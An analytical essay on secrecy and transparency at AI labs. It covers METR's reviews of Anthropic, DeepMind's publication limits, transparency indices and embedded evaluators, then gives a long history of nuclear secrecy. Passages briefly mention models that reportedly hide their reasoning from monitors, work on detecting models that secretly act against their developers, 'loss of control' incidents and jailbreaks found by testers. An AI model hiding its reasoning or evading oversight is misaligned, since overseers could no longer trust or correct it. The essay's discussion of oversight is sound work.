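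Anthropic's dealings with METR are a small test of his main claim, that insiders judge their own safety badly without outside scrutiny. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument that the risk from automated research was very low. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the acceleration threshold. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold. Anthropic had already been saying that this might happen imminently, so METR may not have changed the company's mind, but METR reached the more worrying conclusion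 first.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR therefore could not show the public the reasons for its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers its spring pilot study of rogue AI agents at four companies, notes no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. The comparison is rough because the subjects differ, but outsiders learned less about AI R&D acceleration, which matters most for the endgame.

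Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If the details would speed up other labs, publishing them would increase the risk that METR was investigating. When OpenAI released its perplexity figures, Kokotajlo thanked it for sharing and added "More than Anthropic did!", according to Mowshowitz.

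McCandlish's reason applies to some kinds of information much more than others. An explanation of what is driving the speed-up could help a rival copy it. A graph of how fast models are improving mainly shows that the speed-up is happening, which can change what people believe. Before METR's assessment, someone could argue from released models alone that progress hadn't generally accelerated. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this argument fails once unreleased models are included. Labs in the endgame should therefore publish their rate of progress and their safety case by default, and let several independent teams examine the methods in confidence. METR's single team is far smaller than Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers, and other people can't easily catch one team's mistake when the public can't see the evidence.

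## What secrecy costs collective safety work

Much of the burden of keeping a result secret falls on people outside the lab. The calculation for weighing a single result represented this burden by one number, *k*. A lab that estimates *k* from its own experience will notice the guards, the vetting and the awkward conversations, but not the year a university researcher spent on a method the lab had already found useless, because nobody will tell the lab about it. Labs therefore probably underestimate *k* even when they try to be fair.

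### Errors that outsiders could have caught

A lab's own reviewers tend to share its assumptions, and some made the decisions they are reviewing. Suppose each reader of a safety argument has a 5% chance of noticing a certain flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all of them miss it is 36% with twenty readers and less than 1% with a hundred. Colleagues often miss the same things, so adding twenty insiders would help less than this calculation suggests, while adding a few outsiders might help more.

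Outside researchers can't help if they don't know how a lab ran its tests. A high score means little if the model saw the questions during training, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that none of the 13 companies it graded adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their evaluations. Companies publish many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests.

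When outsiders get access, they find problems. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), they obtained "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. METR's objections to Anthropic's risk report in 2026 are a more recent example. These cases make it hard to believe that insiders find every error, though they don't show how many remain hidden.

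### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, argued that in a long peacetime rivalry over military technology, secrecy weakens the organisation that keeps it. He accepted that openness also helps an adversary, but he thought the open side gained more. His title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who called secrecy the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness the best weapon of a democracy. Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, had cited a version of this remark when he argued for openness in *Secrecy in Science* (1987).

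Kantrowitz starts from Karl Popper's view that science progresses by trying out unexpected ideas and eliminating errors. Secrecy interferes with both. People in a hierarchy seldom listen to a really new idea until its inventor has won support elsewhere, which is much harder if the project is secret. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight that the stronger side wins, even if both sides argue in technical language. He expected the damage to be greatest in projects that attempt a large advance, since small advances need little new knowledge.

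A lab's belief that it can control its best model could easily become a cherished error, since giving it up might delay a product and embarrass whoever chose the safety method. Capability research has some protection against such errors, because a training method that doesn't work produces a worse model, and even a senior manager can't dismiss its low scores for long. A safety method can fail without producing a bad score, particularly if the model hides what it is doing. If Kantrowitz is right about cherished errors, secrecy should therefore harm safety research more than capability research.

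Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts an organisation gradually. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order forbidding officials to classify information to conceal crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. Kantrowitz read the list as a guide to what officials use secrecy for. When people see colleagues abuse secrecy and go unpunished, they do the same. Because this takes time, a new organisation can keep secrets effectively during an emergency, and he gave the scientific organisations set up at the start of the Second World War as an example. This fits the view that secrecy should wait for the endgame, but only if the endgame is short.

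Kantrowitz's remedy was to fund cheap, unclassified research that had no connection with the secret programmes. His main evidence came from cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had objected to public work by a handful of mathematicians, partly because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz inferred that the agency expected a small open effort to find things that the best secret efforts abroad would miss, and he asked whether such an effort might also find things the NSA would miss. The argument is clever, but the agency may have worried only about countries without good cryptographers.

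There are several good objections to the essay. Kantrowitz gave few examples, and his observation that technology grew fastest in open societies has many other possible explanations. He admitted that researchers, himself included, are biased towards openness because publishing advances their careers. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret without obviously decaying. Kantrowitz could answer that customers eventually test those products, since he distrusted activities that face neither public scrutiny nor a free market. That answer doesn't apply to AI labs that keep their best models for internal use, because no customer tests those models.

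Some secretive agencies have done good technical work for decades, which is the hardest fact for Kantrowitz to explain. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. Nobody knows how well the agency would have done in the open, but its record is hard to reconcile with inevitable decline. The harm from secrecy may instead stay roughly constant, in which case a lab could reasonably accept it for as long as a hazard lasted. Kantrowitz's claim about cherished errors is therefore more convincing than his claim that the harm from secrecy steadily grows.

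### Repeated failures and outdated models

Suppose five labs each spend six months on the same flawed monitoring method. If the first had published its failure before the others began, it would have saved them a total of 24 months of work. Worse, a lab might get a misleadingly good result. If each lab has a 10% chance of this, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five will be fooled and rely on the method without knowing that it failed at other labs.

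Nobody can measure how often secrecy leads researchers to duplicate work, since the failures are hidden. It happens with capability results, as people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws when DeepMind published them. Safety researchers presumably duplicate work too. Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders in 2025, so other groups could take them into account before investing in the tool. But MIRI never published most of its unsuccessful secret programme, so a newcomer could spend years on an approach that MIRI has already tried. Repeated work can be useful as independent confirmation, but only if somebody can compare the results.

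Secrecy also leaves outside researchers studying weaker or older models than the ones labs have. Researchers who want to look inside a model need its weights, which usually means using an open-weight model that is less capable than the leading closed ones. Those who only need a model's answers can use a commercial product, but the lab may have had the model for months before releasing it. If a lab uses a model internally for six months before release and a study takes another six, the model is at least a year old when the findings appear.

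Some of what outside researchers learn from public models will still apply to newer systems. A weakness in the way developers train models to refuse requests may persist for several generations. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning could work well on every public model and fail on one that hides its reasoning, as some unreleased models reportedly do. Outsiders can't know which of their findings will carry over, and insiders who do know may not be allowed to say.

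### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) explains that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI also had to wait six months, to stop competitors from benefiting. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four to seven months, so a six-month wait could cover much of the period in which a paper would help a rival.

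More worryingly, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and research on weaknesses in models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing weaknesses in a rival's chatbot can be hazardous until the rival fixes them, which would justify a private warning and a short delay. A finding that Google's model does worse than others is much harder to call hazardous, and customers and safety researchers need to know about it.

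DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. The critical accounts come from unnamed people. Outsiders haven't seen the papers, so they can't tell whether a review stopped dangerous research or protected the company's reputation, which is part of the problem with such rules.

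Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may be too pessimistic about that case, because the reported embargo applied to generative AI, not protein research.

Stricter rules might also drive researchers away. Scientists build a reputation outside their own company by publishing papers, so those who can't publish have less to show their next employer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, predicted that if the US government restricted publishing, a significant number of researchers would choose to work elsewhere. DeepMind's recent staffing figures seem to support this. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where researchers work, found that DeepMind hired about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left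 in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said only that the decline "coincided" with the tighter rules. The ratio's starting point is almost two years before the Financial Times report, and two end points can't show whether the fall sped up after the rules changed. Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race. Many also disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. In the same month, Fortune (2026) described stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout at the lab.

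A wish to publish also doesn't easily explain where the departing researchers went. In the 12 months before August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and both companies withhold most of their capability research. Anthropic does publish a lot of safety work, which may have attracted some of them. A better test would compare departures among people whose papers the new rules blocked with departures among similar colleagues, but Zeki's published figures don't allow this comparison.

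If researchers leave a lab over its publication rules, the field may lose little, because they can do safety work elsewhere. The lab loses more, and because departing researchers take some of its secrets with them, the rules could cause the kind of leaks they were meant to prevent.

### Public decisions without the facts

*Security Classification of Information*, a history and analysis of American secrecy rules, describes how officials can claim inside knowledge that they refuse to share. Citizens, and often Congress, must then accept the officials' decision on the assurance that they would agree if they knew the facts. AI companies put lawmakers in a similar position when they base their arguments about regulation on models nobody else has seen.

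Kantrowitz's example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Whether it could work depended on whether an attacker could build decoys that the defence would mistake for warheads. Research on countermeasures was secret, so experts publicly disagreed about how to interpret evidence that the public couldn't examine. Kantrowitz would have kept the decoy designs secret but made the science behind them public. AI labs could similarly keep the details of a dangerous capability secret but publish the evidence that a model has it.

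Missing facts also make it hard to judge whether one lab is worse than another. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Without comparable counts from other labs, a legislator can't tell whether OpenAI is more careless than they are or whether its incidents are just better documented.

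The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what companies tell the public. It scores companies out of 100 on 100 kinds of disclosure, covering the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model's properties and test results, and how people use it. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40.69, about 17 points less than the year before. The average in the first edition, in 2023, was 37.

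The fall in the mean score exaggerates the change in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and graded four companies for the first time. Those four scored between 14 and 32, while the other nine averaged about 49, so adding the four companies alone lowered the mean by about eight points.

But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, although stricter indicators may explain part of these changes. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. OpenAI and Google were among six companies that scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

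A high transparency score doesn't make a company safe, and some of the details companies leave out could help competitors. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but it has less to lose from openness than a company trying to build the most powerful model. The scores also predate the events of 2026. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the scores don't reflect OpenAI's later decision to disclose its perplexity figures.

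### Publishing safety work and hiding capabilities

The simplest way to reduce these harms is to publish safety results and keep capability results private. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post addressed mainly to governments, proposes that states publish their alignment code, training procedures and evaluations even while they compete. A country that shares a method for detecting deceptive answers makes its rivals' systems safer, which reduces the risk that anyone loses control of an AI system. The post argues that the lead a country gives up by sharing is small compared with the reduction in risk.

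The post claims too confidently that alignment methods give no competitive advantage, because a model that people can reliably control is also more useful to a company or an army. It acknowledges that some methods, such as RLHF, improve both safety and capabilities. For those methods, it proposes removing the capability-relevant details where possible and otherwise accepting a small downside.

This arrangement lets outside researchers correct published safety work, reduces duplication and gives the lab's researchers publications they can be credited for. But outsiders still can't check whether a published monitor works on a model they aren't allowed to use. If the lab decides what counts as safety research, it can also still withhold unflattering results. The post proposes giving that decision to an independent authority, similar to the US standards agency NIST, and requiring developers to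 disclose alignment failures.

Labs partly follow this approach, and they do so voluntarily. Anthropic generally keeps its capability research private and publishes many safety studies. The DeepMind case suggests that a company can easily treat an awkward safety finding as commercially sensitive.

### Confidential sharing

Safety researchers can also share unpublished work among themselves, as in the network that Soares proposed for interpretability. In a more formal version, several safety labs would run a private research space together. Independent researchers could join if they signed a confidentiality agreement, promised not to compete, and accepted limits on what they publish. They would then see the labs' unpublished work without becoming employees.

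Such a group could stop its members from repeating each other's failures and give a secret project some outside criticism. It would not inform legislators or the public. It might also attract few people, since academics and doctoral students need publications. Each new member could leak information. If the group admits only people who already agree about which ideas are dangerous, it will share their blind spots.

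Friends at different companies often share information informally, but a formal research space of this kind seems to have got no further than forum proposals. Someone who proposed a similar scheme asked around and found nobody whose problem it would solve. That suggests many researchers either get what they need through friends or need access to the models themselves, which a reading group can't provide.

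### Sharing between labs

Frontier labs have the staff and computing power to check each other's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI called the joint exercise the first of its kind. It tested Claude for problems such as hallucination, jailbreaking and scheming.

A rival is a useful critic because it gains nothing by overlooking a flaw. The labs in the 2025 exercise also published their findings, which usually doesn't happen when information is shared confidentially. However, they tested only released models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out. The exercise therefore partly avoided the problem of outsiders' ignorance but not that of outdated systems. A lab also can't learn from the test results which safety methods its rival tried and abandoned.

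Labs could fix that more easily by sharing lists of safety methods that had failed. Such a list would rarely help anyone train a stronger model, and in the example of the five labs it would warn the one that had been fooled. A lab might hesitate to share its list if the failures showed that its current product was unsafe, but the other labs would have even more reason to want it.

### Structured access for outside researchers

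Labs have offered some outsiders structured access for several years. The US AI Safety Institute announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before and after release, and the 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took place under the Anthropic agreement.

Early access largely removes the problem of studying old systems, if it includes the models the lab uses internally. It also lets outsiders catch errors before release. But a tester who can only send questions to a model can observe its behaviour, not the training that caused it. SecureBio had a week with unreleased versions of GPT-5.5, which was enough for some tests but hardly for a long investigation. Companies also usually choose the testers, so an independent critic may never get access.

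Whether this kind of access helps the public depends on publication rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers for its evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic can stop it from publishing any errors it finds.

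### Embedded evaluators

The most ambitious arrangement brings outsiders into the company. Amodei proposed this in his September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic to it. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious people, and some, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The aim is for a few outside evaluators to examine this information, which the public can't see, and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

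Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

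Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison is somewhat too favourable, because a bank can't dismiss its inspectors. Both labs' programmes are voluntary and the companies choose their evaluators, so an evaluator who is too harsh might not be invited back.

Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's first announced partner was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may do good work, but readers would have more reason to trust the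 same findings from METR.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and expects to assess the company's monitors.
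- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how a lab can limit an investigation without blocking it. Apollo's six researchers will spend four months examining agreed claims about particular models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee is unlikely to speak freely under that rule.

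Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms help protect against the suppression of bad news, though a company could still find a confidential detail in almost any embarrassing document to justify a redaction.

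Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He also noted that OpenAI linked them to its White House Accord commitments without mentioning that promise.

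Employee-like access deals well with the problem of outdated systems, and it gives a lab critics who can find errors its own staff have missed or are attached to. It does less to prevent duplicated work, because METR, which will have this access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, presumably can't tell one company which confidential methods failed at the other. Most researchers also remain as uninformed as before, and lawmakers must trust conclusions whose evidence they may not see, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research acceleration.

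The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. With little extra work, labs could also state whether each redaction was made for safety, commercial advantage or legal reasons, and have a second evaluator who had read the hidden passage confirm the reason. Readers could then distinguish redactions that protect the public from those that protect the lab, without seeing the hidden text.

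## What nuclear secrecy did and failed to do, 1939 to 1979

People have probably tried harder to keep nuclear weapons secret than any other technology. The effort began in 1939 with letters between a few physicists, and by 1979 the US government was suing a small magazine. In between, secrecy was tested by scientific journals, spies, foreign governments and three young physicists using a library, and the results varied a lot.

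When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy, a process called fission. If it also releases new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a growing chain reaction. A bomb needs fissile material, which in practice means uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it is laborious because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium forms from ordinary uranium inside a reactor. Chemists can extract it more easily, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to design.

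### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew about fission. He applied for a patent and transferred it to the British Navy to keep it secret. According to the historian Spencer Weart (Physics Today, 1976), British physicists suspected that Szilard wanted money, and they found the idea of scientific secrecy entirely foreign. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of a chain reaction in 1934 but did little with the idea. Secrecy was easy at this stage because almost nobody else was interested.

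The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published it almost at once. Early the next year, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that a chain reaction might be possible, all within about a week (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Only two people had had the idea in the previous six years, so the time to rediscovery had fallen from years to days. Leo Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep the idea quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

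Szilard soon won over Edward Teller. Fermi, who worked with Szilard at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction too unlikely to justify secrecy. On 17 March 1939 the three met in Washington to decide whether to publish their latest results. Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to accept the majority's decision. The agreement soon became pointless, because on 18 March Joliot's team in Paris published a paper in *Nature* showing that fission releases neutrons. On 22 April the team published an estimate of how many, which was high enough for a chain reaction.

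Joliot knew what Szilard wanted, because Szilard had written to him in February and another émigré physicist had cabled his team at the end of March. The team replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. Ord adds that Joliot, like Fermi, had a conflict of interest because he wanted to publish discoveries he had worked hard for. Szilard also couldn't guarantee in a private letter that other laboratories would withhold their results, or that Joliot would get the credit if he withheld his.

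On 29 April the *New York Times* reported that huge fission explosions might be possible. The same day, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project followed immediately. The Paris team's decision to publish had undone everyone else's restraint, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But three people had already thought of the chain reaction independently, so the team's silence might have gained only a few months.

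### Censorship by agreement

Secrecy had a better chance once the war had begun. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a short paper he had written for the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. It was about getting atomic energy from uranium-238, the common form of uranium, and it amounted to the idea of a plutonium bomb. Turner wondered whether to withhold it, and Szilard persuaded him to. Soon afterwards the same journal published a paper by Edwin McMillan's group in California on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Scientists who understood its importance protested.

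That year the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee under the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it told them which to hold back. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so its authors could still claim priority after the war. Breit and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, corresponded about the scheme with Fermi, Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, among others, according to Open Library's record of the letters. Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter and submitted two letters about it. The details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

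Breit's scheme dealt with the problems that had made Szilard's attempt fail. Physicists no longer had to give up credit for their work, and each could expect the others to hold back too, because the same committee saw everyone's papers. The danger was also more obvious in wartime, and the Paris team had broken up when Germany invaded France. The scheme depended on goodwill at first, but the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in his book *Restricted Data* that self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication" (quoted in World BEYOND War's *Secrecy, Science, and the National So-Called Security State*).

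Some important results were published anyway and did surprisingly little damage. Soviet physicists published measurements of reactor materials in 1940, and German physicists published their own work on neptunium in 1942. Ord finds no sign that the countries that would have gained most from such papers noticed them at the time. The Soviet programme did use McMillan's paper, but only in 1943, after its spies reported that plutonium was important.

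### The graphite measurements

The best-known success of this secrecy was the withholding of a measurement of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they are more likely to cause fission. Graphite is cheap, while the main alternative, heavy water, came almost entirely from one plant in Norway. In 1940 Fermi and his colleagues at Columbia found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi objected, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard.

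In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, so the German project relied on heavy water instead. Allied forces repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that produced it and destroyed its stocks, and Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In popular accounts, Szilard's secrecy kept Hitler from getting the bomb.

Historians broadly accept that Bothe's result was misleading, probably because his graphite was impure, and that it steered Germany towards heavy water. They disagree about whether anyone in Germany discovered the error. Ord thinks no one did. The historian Mark Walker has argued that army scientists knew impurities could explain the result and decided that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, especially with Norwegian heavy water available. If Walker is right, they would have learned little from Fermi's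 figure.

It is also unclear whether publication would have corrected the mistake. One of the Soviet papers that went unnoticed in 1940 appeared in the *Physical Review* and correctly reported how good a moderator graphite was. But a paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to miss. British scientists had made the same error as Bothe, and the Americans later corrected them, so a correct value from a trusted source could make a difference.

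Even with graphite, Germany would have had other problems. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, while a heavy-water reactor needed only one or two. The German teams mostly arranged their uranium in layers and didn't try the much better lattice of separate lumps until February 1945. The German authorities had already decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb. Katja Grace's study of Szilard, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced, examined whether he had really foreseen the danger and reduced it. She concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons. Withholding the graphite figure was still a good decision, since it required little sacrifice and the people who withheld it couldn't know how the German project would go.

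### What the silence gave away

In 1940, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals in a university library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

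Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and doubts that the United States had any realistic way to prevent it. He may well be right, since any censorship strict enough to hide the results would also have left a gap in the published research. But Flerov's letter gave the Soviet leadership less new information than people often suppose. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, had already passed on a summary of Britain's MAUD report in September 1941, which concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. The Soviet government expanded its programme after receiving both warnings, so nobody can say how much Flerov's letter contributed.

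### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

About half a million people worked on the American bomb programme at some point, and most had no idea what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, relied on compartmentalisation, so workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned how to read their dials but not what the dials measured. Oppenheimer won a partial exception for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Its scientists could discuss the whole project with each other, which he thought they needed to do to solve its problems.

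Compartmentalisation could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist that they be told so that they could store it safely. The rules also kept scientists out of policy discussions. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to discuss how the government should use the weapon. Ord considers this a large mistake, since much of the best thinking about atomic weapons came from scientists.

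Germany and Japan seem to have learned very little about the project, but the Soviet Union, then an American ally, learned a great deal. One Soviet participant estimated that the material came to 10,000 typed pages. The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes how he met a courier in Santa Fe in June 1945 and handed over a description of the plutonium bomb with a detailed diagram. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, also passed on parts of the design.

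Compartmentalisation limited what Greenglass could reveal, but it could do little to limit Fuchs, because his job required him to understand the bomb's core. Spies rarely acted for money. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better, and some spies took offence when offered money.

According to Ord, a common estimate is that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The two-year figure comes from the historian Richard Rhodes and rests mainly on Soviet scientists learning about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. By the same estimate, American secrecy might have delayed the Soviet bomb by another year or two if the spies had failed.

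### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed the most valuable secret, which was that an atomic bomb could work. Until then, a government had to risk enormous sums without knowing whether it would get a weapon. The Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme after the bombing.

Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of how the project had separated uranium, built reactors and made plutonium. Groves had commissioned it because he knew his scientists would soon return to their universities and talk, and he wanted a clear line between what they could discuss and what could send them to prison. MacKenzie also mentions an idealistic wish for informed public debate and a practical wish to head off lurid speculation. The report alarmed some British officials, though it left out implosion, the method of detonating the plutonium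 bomb by squeezing its core with explosives.

The Smyth Report would have helped most countries greatly, but Soviet scientists used it mainly to confirm what their spies had reported. They did learn one new detail from the first edition, which mentioned reactor poisoning, in which products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials had meant to keep this secret and cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the cut, and realized that poisoning was a problem to worry about.

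Physicists began testing what they could publish about the bomb. In early 1946, nine of them in Philadelphia sent a publisher a book on the subject that they had written from published sources. They claimed that a physicist in any country could work out everything in it from the Smyth Report and the scientific literature. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the book as a statement about the futility of scientific secrecy. The book soon ran into trouble, partly because nobody was sure what the law allowed.

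### How long the monopoly could last

American officials disagreed widely about how long their monopoly would last. In 1944 Bush and his deputy, James Conant, told the Secretary of War that another country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves suggested it could take as long as twenty, partly because he was counting on Western control of uranium ore. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

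The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer helped write for the State Department, treated the American nuclear monopoly as temporary and gave no date for its end. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material. Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory had reasoned similarly. CERN Courier reports that they warned that the ideas behind the bomb couldn't stay secret and that many nations could build one if they had the material.

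The United States presented a stricter version, known as the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union didn't accept it. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude from these negotiations that support for radical international control can be broad but also "tenuous and cynical", and that secrecy plays an important and perhaps harmful role.

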